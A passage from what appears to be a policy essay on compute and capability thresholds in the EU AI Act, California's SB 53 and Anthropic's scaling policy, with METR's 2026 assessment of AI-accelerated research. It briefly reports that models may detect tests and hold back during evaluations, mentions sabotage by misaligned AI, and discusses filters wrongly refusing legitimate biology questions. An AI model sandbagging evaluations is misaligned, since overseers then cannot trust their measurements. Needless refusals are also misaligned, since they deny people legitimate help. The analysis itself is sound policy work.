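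$$\frac{10^{25}}{6} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

a year later and about 2.8 × 10^23 after two years. Meanwhile, the computation that goes into the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. So a fixed threshold catches a growing number of models while also missing models that match the ones it was meant to catch.

People who call the threshold outdated therefore disagree about which way to move it. Heim and Koessler give better efficiency as a reason to lower it, and they give two reasons to raise it. Experience may show that models just over the threshold are harmless, and cheaper computing brings in smaller companies that find the duties harder to bear.

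How a compute threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. Suppose lawmakers worry about models that could help a novice make a biological weapon. A model with that ability does not become safer because a stronger one comes out, so the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, unless society's defenses also improve. If lawmakers worry instead about the newest models, whose abilities nobody has studied yet, the threshold should track the compute used to train those models.

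The Commission takes the second view of the AI Act, reading "high-impact capabilities" as a standard that rises as the best models improve. California defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, a standard that does not change with the state of the art. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) acknowledges that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. Counting training compute more accurately cannot settle this disagreement about what the thresholds are for.

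### Compute that no threshold counts

A model also uses computation when it answers a question or carries out a task, and it can use more by reasoning for longer or by trying many solutions and keeping the best. Ansari finds that none of the threshold regimes counts this computation. In Ansari's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might, by working longer on each answer, match an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass.

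Most tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, limit how much computation the agent may use. *More compute, more capability*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that raising this limit changes agents' measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. Earlier, in March 2026, the institute published results suggesting that modest limits understate what models can do in cybersecurity.

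If the computation used to run a model were added to its training total, the sum would grow with the model's popularity. A homework helper with a billion users might pass any threshold, while a hacking tool with ten users stayed far below it. A regulator could count the computation per task instead, but users can choose how long a model works, and nobody knows before release what they will choose. The omission of this computation from training totals is a reason to look at other measures too, but not to stop looking at training compute in the meantime.

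### Which models the thresholds catch

The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the EU's threshold. It thinks another 22 are probably under the threshold but cannot confidently rule them out. The list ends at about the middle of 2025, so the number today must be higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028.

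Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models. Six of them, including the French company Mistral's first Mistral Large model, lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An error within the Commission's 30 percent margin could change whether these six cross the EU's threshold. xAI's Grok-3 used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so no plausible correction would take it below the threshold.

Outsiders can easily get a model's training compute wrong. When a developer does not disclose enough, Epoch AI estimates the figure from test scores. It checked this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator who relied on that estimate would have wrongly concluded that the model exceeded a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

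Even correct training-compute figures can be misleading. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Many of these models used far less, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

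If Kaplan counted training compute the way California does, SB 53 requires no transparency report for most of those models, although some were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic would still have company-wide duties if it had trained even one model above 10^26 operations. But the transparency report is the part of the law that gives the public information about each new model.

Kaplan's post, which mainly concerns pretraining loss, a rival measure of progress, also gives scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Set beside Epoch AI's estimates of compute, the scores show how loose the link has become:

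| Model | Estimated training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 137 |

A threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have covered GPT-4.5 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored higher. The compute estimates are rough, and Epoch AI thinks Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have used anything from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The link between compute and test scores is stronger across larger differences in compute. Epoch AI's work on model counts calls training compute a useful proxy because models trained with more of it tend to do better on tests.

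### How a developer can contest the presumption

The AI Act already has ways to correct both kinds of mistake, starting with notification. A developer must give notice within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Because developers plan how much computing a large training run will use before it starts, the notice can be due before training ends. The developer must give its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at that number.

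A developer may argue in the same notice that its model should not be classified this way. It can use test results, or forecasts of them, to try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a model with mediocre scores has a better chance at 1.1 × 10^25 than at 10^26. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The developer cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards, because a model that needs safeguards still has risks for the developer to manage.

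The duties continue while the Commission considers the developer's argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the developer. It can reverse its decision later if the facts change or the developer misled it.

This provisional application protects the public during the dispute. But it can be hard on a company that turns out to be right, because nobody refunds the money it spent on evaluations, and the guidelines give the Commission no deadline for deciding. A deadline of, say, two months would remove much of the unfairness and be easier to defend than a general suspension.

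The European Commission can designate a model under the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, so it could designate a model that becomes powerful only when it runs as an agent. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

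The weak point is the Commission's lack of staff and information. It has to find a model before it can act, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify it. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) already described the Commission as under-resourced. Handling dozens of rebuttals a year would leave it even less time to look for capable models below the threshold.

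### The pressure to change 10^25

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that, in July 2025, the Commission planned to brief EU governments that September on updating the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it, together with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission said it preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules, which is probably why the July 2026 amendments did not change the threshold.

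That October, the Commission's research arm published six reports on general-purpose models. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists the compute threshold, safety benchmarks and a model's reach among their subjects. In February 2026, an internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but moved the criteria for systemic risk to a list of less urgent work, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

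Raising the threshold before developing better criteria favors developers more than the public. A higher threshold would immediately free some models from regulatory duties, while better criteria would help the Commission designate capable models that the threshold misses. Until it had those criteria, the Commission would impose fewer unnecessary duties but overlook a larger number of capable models.

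By April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens more models were about to exceed it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the threshold was based on technology from two and a half years earlier and saw a conflict between keeping up with the market and keeping the law predictable. In September, a month after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

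The Commission has been slow, but caution has some merit here. Suppose it had simply raised the threshold in line with the fourfold annual growth of the largest training runs. Over two and a half years, 10^25 would have become

$$10^{25} \times 4^{2.5} = 3.2 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below that, including some at the frontier.

### Suspending, raising, adding or filtering

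The main proposals differ widely in which models they would release. The figures here come from the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate.

| Option | What it would catch automatically | What it would release |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the presumption | Nothing | All 25 |
| Raise the threshold to 2 × 10^25 | 16 of the 25 | 9, including the first Mistral Large |
| Raise it to 10^26 | 2 of the 25, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 | 23, and most Claude models released in 2026 |
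| Require high compute and high revenue | Large companies' biggest models | Smaller companies' models, however capable |
| Accept high compute or high test scores | All 25, and capable models under 10^25 | None |
| Keep 10^25 as a first filter | All 25, for notification and testing | Weaker models, from the heavier duties |

Suspending the EU presumption would still leave the most advanced models regulated, because the Act covers any model with high-impact capabilities. But the compute threshold makes developers notify the Commission. Without it, the Commission would have to find the models and prove what they can do, even though the developers hold most of the evidence. A suspension would also cut off the compute figures and test results that the Commission needs to choose a better threshold.

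No particular event would end a suspension of training-compute thresholds. Neither a court nor a study can permanently settle how much training compute makes a model dangerous, because the answer changes as training methods improve. A suspension would also do nothing about capable models below the threshold, which it already leaves out. The European Commission's delegated powers let it adjust thresholds and add tests or other indicators, so an open-ended suspension would probably need a new law. California would certainly need a new law to do the same.

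Raising the figure is the easiest change, and there is a good case for a modest increase if the EU's target is the frontier. Most of the nine models that a threshold of 2 × 10^25 would no longer cover date from 2023 or 2024, and the best models are now far better. Raising it to 10^26 is much riskier. It would give the EU the same blind spot as California, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is so uncertain that the new threshold might cover only one of the 25 models.

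Adding a second criterion makes a rule narrower if a model must meet both conditions, and wider if meeting either one is enough. California narrows its heavier duties with a revenue test. This spares small companies, which is sensible when the duty is expensive, but a startup's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users to catch the most widely used. User numbers are not available before release, and capability tests are also disputed, so either would work better as an addition to the compute threshold than as a replacement.

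Heim and Koessler prefer to keep compute as a first filter. They think a compute threshold can also justify precautions, as long as the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. The EU could move toward this without changing the law. Heim and Koessler suggest that the codes of practice, which explain how developers can comply, should vary the required safeguards with test results.

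The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker is much more skeptical of compute thresholds. According to Ansari's summary, she argues that they are shortsighted because they ignore the computation a model uses after training and assume a stable link between compute and risk. She thinks the link is unstable and can reverse, so a model with more training compute may be less risky than one with less. Heim and Koessler replied in 2024 that her criticism lacked nuance about what the thresholds are for, since a first filter does not have to measure risk accurately.

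Developments since then have mostly supported Hooker's factual claims. Heim and Koessler expected improvements after pre-training to be incremental and unlikely to let a model match others trained with many times its compute. Reinforcement learning has made this much less certain, and Claude models have advanced the frontier with less compute than outsiders assumed. But her argument counts against relying on compute alone, which Heim and Koessler also oppose. It is weaker against a filter that errs on the side of catching too many models, since a weak model above the threshold can be exempted through rebuttal.

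A filter should have a low threshold because a model it catches unnecessarily can be checked and released, while a model it misses may never be checked. Heim and Koessler warn that a threshold below the frontier burdens regulators and companies with models that later turn out to be safe, and with 300 models that burden could be serious. The first step should therefore be light, such as a short notice with a compute estimate and a few test scores, with more demanding duties only for models that do well on the tests.

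Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar position in the California report. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want policymakers to be able to replace the measure itself as well as update the number. SB 53 only partly allows this. The Department of Technology can recommend a new definition every year, but the old one stays in force until the legislature acts. The recommendations would be harder to ignore if the legislature committed to voting on each one by a set date.

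A narrow suspension could still make sense for one developer close to the threshold, as in the earlier example of a coming audit and an expensive facility with no other use. The Commission could reasonably let such a developer delay building the facility while still requiring the notice, the tests and incident reports. The guidelines don't provide for a partial pause, so the developer would have to ask a court for one and show irreparable harm. Few companies that can afford a training run of that size could show such harm.

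## Whether to suspend capability thresholds

Capability thresholds depend on tests, surveys and judgment because no log records what a model can do. By contrast, a regulator who doubts a training-compute figure can ask for the developer's logs. Most capability thresholds are in safety policies that AI companies wrote for themselves, so the same company sets the threshold, measures its own models and decides whether to act. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had not reached its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. Outside reviewers doubted this, and in November Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, taking into account what it expected from future models.

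### How companies tie safeguards to capabilities

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed levels of capability and the safeguards each would need, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not have them ready in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for later laws, including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

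In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That is a serious argument, although Anthropic concedes that the situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds:

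| Threshold | What the AI could do | What Anthropic plans |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Keep its present filters, access controls and security, or better |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers |
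| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Automated research | Fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, outside review |

The policy is voluntary, but SB 53 makes some of what companies publish legally binding. Large developers must publish a plan for catastrophic risks that explains how they define and assess their thresholds, and they must follow it. They may change the plan if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

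SB 53 can hold a developer to its commitments, but the developer decides what those commitments are. The law does not say what to do when the evidence about a threshold is unclear. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law.

### Why the tests leave so much doubt

Many tests have become too easy. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Models had reached the top of the scale on most of the tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. The sample was so small that, even if it had been random and unanimous, as many as 17 percent of the staff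 could have disagreed. In May, METR (2026) found that the version of the report it first received did not adequately support its conclusion.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August, Anthropic's clearest tests no longer registered improvements. A model with a perfect score might be slightly or vastly better than the test requires, so the score cannot rule out that the model has crossed a higher threshold.

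Harder tests have a different problem, which METR's "time horizon" illustrates. METR gives a model tasks and records how long each one takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results to find the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The curve has roughly the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b},$$

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model. For an 80 percent chance of success, the figure was only 27 minutes. Those two numbers imply that b is about 0.58, which is a very flat curve. If the model's success rate on five-hour tasks rose from 50 to 60 percent, its estimated horizon would double. With ten tasks of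 that length, one more success could do it.

The upper limit of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, the 95 percent interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If a company had set its threshold at 40 hours, a working week, it could not have told whether the model had crossed it. Testing on more long tasks would narrow the interval, but METR would first have to time skilled people doing them.

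A model may also recognize a test and behave differently than it would in real use. Anthropic writes in its policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. If a model holds back during tests, the tests are more likely to miss a capability. Nobody can measure this error against a better instrument and subtract it, as they can with the bias in the Teledyne air monitors.

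### The threshold for faster AI progress

Anthropic counts its automated research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts the threshold as met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI gave such help. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models.
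- It is plausible that automated research is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and makes training three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in compute. A year at double speed would be worth 9 × 9, or 81-fold. A year at 1.9 times the normal speed would be worth

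$$9^{1.9} \approx 65\text{-fold}.$$

Once AI has this effect, Anthropic plans to pursue "moonshot" security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems. It also plans to examine its models for dangerous tendencies and publish the findings, subject to review by at least one disinterested outside expert. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter. For example, developers should be able to show that hackers backed by leading states could not steal their models and that not even their chief executives could misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to follow these recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models.

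### What Anthropic and METR reported in 2026

Anthropic wrote in its public report for August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

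METR was right about that. A difference of 0.03 is not meaningful when the uncertainty is many times larger. Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate but left out how close and how uncertain that estimate was.

METR's staff took no payment and spent 11 weeks on the question, from August 12 to October 29, using internal data and about 15 interviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because METR describes the threshold as an early warning. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also wrote that the public August report "overall understates"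 the acceleration.

The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the period up to October. Anthropic combines many test scores in an index called AECI, its version of an index by Epoch AI. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, METR's broader judgment was about 2, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

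Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show others how to go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

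Early in November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the prospectus, writing that it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models, according to the new wording quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, in the technical report on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

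### The chance that the factor was over 2

METR's interval allows a rough estimate of p, the probability that growth in the index had at least doubled. The calculation treats the interval as a probability curve, as in the earlier example of a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A speedup is a ratio, so it makes sense to work with logarithms. The interval is lopsided even then, because 2.8 is further above 1.9 than 1.5 is below it. If the upper half of the interval sets the spread, one standard deviation is

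$$\frac{\ln 2.8 - \ln 1.9}{1.96} \approx 0.198, \qquad z = \frac{\ln 2 - \ln 1.9}{0.198} \approx 0.26,$$

which makes p about 0.40. Other ways to read the interval give somewhat different answers:

| Reading of METR's figures | Center | p | Acting is better if a miss is worse than a false alarm by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half of the interval sets the spread | 1.9 | 0.34 | 2.0 |
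| Upper half sets the spread | 1.9 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Curve centered on the middle of the interval | 2.05 | 0.56 | 0.8 |

The second reading fits best, because 1.9 is METR's estimate and the upper half describes how far the truth may lie above it. But the choice hardly matters, because under the C/(C + H) rule, anyone who thinks a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm should act on all three readings. That view is easy to defend, since a false alarm costs Anthropic money and slows it somewhat, while a miss leaves it with weaker security and monitoring when its models are improving faster than ever.

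The larger doubt is about what the index shows. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that one of the models, Claude Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Ord gets a speedup of only 1.4 after allowing for this jump. With the same spread as in the second reading, p falls to about 0.04, and acting would be justified only if a miss were at least 27 times as bad as a false alarm.

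METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. When METR varied its method in other ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, although Rodriguez writes that almost every version came out near 2.

There is decent evidence against Ord's reading. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris notes that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic left unredacted. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the comparison with other companies against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, and came away convinced. Still, someone who gives Ord an even chance of being right should put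 p at

$$0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.22,$$

and act if a miss is about four times as bad as a false alarm.

### Why the index is not the threshold

Even a perfect measurement of AECI would leave room for argument, because Anthropic's policy is about something slightly different.

METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, such as a coding problem with a right answer, while the policy covers capabilities as a whole. Progress on messier work may have been slower. But METR also points out that mathematics scores had not started rising much faster even as AI was solving famous open problems, so the tests may miss some progress.

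METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. METR compared the past year with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If the fastest stretch was 10 percent quicker than METR's average, the factor drops from 1.9 to about 1.7. But if AI was already speeding up research during 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and the true factor is higher.

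Anthropic's policy requires only that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, not all of it. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, it raised the rate by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the factor would have been about 1.7 without the other causes. METR's estimate easily meets the policy's requirement.

Faster researchers are another matter again. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That sounds far beyond a doubling, but in Anthropic's example half of normal progress comes from more training compute, which researchers do not speed up. To get from 9-fold to 81-fold while compute still grows threefold, efficiency has to improve 27-fold:

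$$\frac{81}{3} = 27 = 3^3.$$

Better methods therefore have to arrive three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labor and experiments matter equally, so tripling the output of ideas with the same computing power takes nine times as much labor (3²). She estimates that doubling overall progress now requires speeding up researchers about ten times, since the easiest ideas run out sooner.

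Her estimate is close to what the employees reported, but self-reports are weak evidence. The amount of code merged is not much better evidence. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the code is as good as before, this increase implies researchers became more than twice as productive, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree even with that.

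Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The threshold's wording supports her more than the index does, because Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling. Anthropic can expect a doubling before test scores show one, and it relied on this part of the definition in November. The policy already contained the same words in August. Whether Anthropic should have made its determination in August depends on what it expected from the models it was building, and its staff knew far more about that than any outsider.

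### Two defaults when nobody can be sure

A company needs a rule for what to do when it cannot tell whether it has crossed a capability threshold. It can wait for proof that it has, or act as if it has until it can show that it hasn't.

Anthropic used to follow the second rule. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 allowed it to release a model with its lighter safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That month it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. It had not established that the model could significantly help people make biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm.

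Anthropic's current threshold for automated research is met only if "we determine" that the conditions hold, so nothing happens while the company is undecided. The conditions are fairly cautious, because an expected doubling counts and the causal link need only be plausible. But under the 2025 rule, Anthropic's private remark that it might plausibly exceed a factor of 2 would have been enough to start the safeguards in August.

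The policy's standard of proof varies from row to row. For sabotage by misaligned AI, it is enough that a model could plausibly do it. For new kinds of biological weapon, the threshold has risen from AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026. In August, according to The Next Web, the company wrote that its models may significantly help such groups but do not meet the new threshold.

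There is a case for the change, since a good textbook also helps and "significantly" is hard to test. Anthropic made the change openly and published a marked-up copy of the policy. But a new definition deserves the most suspicion when models are close to the old threshold, and Anthropic's were close when it raised the threshold.

Treating thresholds as crossed can also block legitimate work. Suppose that users ask a model a million biology questions a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and a filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. The filter would refuse about 10,000 legitimate questions a day, many of them from students and medical researchers. If the model could not have helped a weapon-maker, those refusals achieve nothing. Anthropic reduces the number of wrongful refusals by exempting trusted users from the filters, but someone has to vet those users.

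For automated research, the burden of safeguards falls mainly on the company. Logs and limits on access slow researchers down, and protection against state hackers is expensive. A rival that waits for proof avoids both burdens, which is Anthropic's argument against acting alone.

The precaution may also never end. When models score near the top of existing tests, a company can rule out little, and each new model is harder to clear than the last. Treating the threshold as crossed then has the same effect as lowering it permanently. A company can avoid this by stating beforehand what evidence would lift the safeguards, such as the model failing a harder test that an outside group designs and runs. This also gives the company, which has the models and the data, more reason to help build that test than it would have if doubt triggered no safeguards.

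One policy can use both rules. Duties that take little effort, such as keeping logs and admitting an outside reviewer, could start as soon as it is plausible that a model has crossed the threshold, while an expensive security project waits for better evidence. However, many protections against model theft take a long time to build, so a company that waits for proof may improve its models several times before the protections are ready.

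### A pause that nobody announces

When the British Treasury paused the pension cost cap, a minister had to tell Parliament. A company that judges its own threshold can get the same result without announcing anything. It can delay a determination, interpret its evidence more strictly or rewrite the threshold. To outsiders, it would look as if the company had not yet reached the threshold.

This objection holds even if Anthropic's employees sincerely believed in August that the factor was below 2. The company had money at stake, it held most of the evidence, and its policy did not require it to act on a close call. Even a careful person in that position will tend to conclude that it is not quite time to act.

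Anthropic did more than most companies would to expose itself to correction. It invited METR in and let it publish an unwelcome conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to reveal. But Anthropic set the terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier review of another part of the August report, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the company made no redactions. In November METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted important evidence, but not what the evidence was.

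Investors had firmer rights. A company that misleads them in a prospectus can face lawsuits, and Anthropic stated its determination in the prospectus. But the public can learn little from the statement about what happens next. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications.

Even if McCandlish is right to keep the evidence from rivals, a government could read it in confidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. California has a less coercive option because SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. The state could ask developers to include the estimate behind each threshold, along with the estimate's margin of error.

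The companies could also close the gap themselves. A company could publish a finding of "crossed", "not crossed" or "unable to tell" for every threshold on a fixed schedule. Its policy would list in advance the duties that follow from "unable to tell", and a missing finding would count as "crossed". Anthropic's public report in August amounted to "not crossed", but the doubts in the private version fit "unable to tell". If Anthropic had published "unable to tell" under this rule, the logs and the outside review would have become duties in August, and the company would have had to decide about the expensive security work once METR reported in November.

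## Setting a limit before the measure is agreed

People can also dispute a measurement before any trigger depends on it. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their models may advance, based partly on a score called perplexity. Twelve days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that a limit on this score could stop a weaker model and let a stronger one through. The developers must now decide whether to adopt a limit anyway or wait for a better measure.

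### What perplexity measures

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. During pre-training it practices this on an enormous amount of text. To score it, testers show it text that it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose that it gave the right token a probability of 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

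$$\frac{-\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.2}{2} \approx 0.92.$$

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is also called log-perplexity. Here the perplexity is 2.5, which means the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the loss. Lower scores are better, so a model breaks a limit by scoring below it.

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI, gives the company's own measurements of loss on its internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

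Loss has advantages as a basis for a limit. It has stayed informative across generations of models, while ordinary tests become too easy. Developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, so it gives an early warning. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of training compute does not capture.

### A limit, then a milestone

Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and a milestone developers must reach before they go past it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Once developers reached the milestone, they would move on to the next limit. PYMNTS pointed out that he proposed no value for the first limit and no date.

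The milestone could be as disputed as the measure. Somebody has to decide whether a new monitoring method is good enough, and a developer with an expensive training run on hold will want it approved. A long-stop date would not help, because it would lift the limit whether or not monitoring had improved. The standard could instead name an outside judge and describe the test that a monitoring method has to pass.

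Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his own measure:

- Developers use different test text and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Predicting text is not a task anyone cares about for its own sake.
- Loss misses progress outside pre-training. Letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its loss.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss possible. Some text is unpredictable, so the score can never reach zero, and small gains matter more as it nears the floor.

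The limits are hard to space because the floor is unknown. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.90 to 0.80 removes a third of the avoidable loss, while going from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of what is left. Limits set at equal steps of 0.05 would therefore allow a proportionally bigger advance each time.

### How a cap could stop the wrong model

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it for a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and other news accounts report the same figures. The last column shows what a cap at 0.89 would have done:

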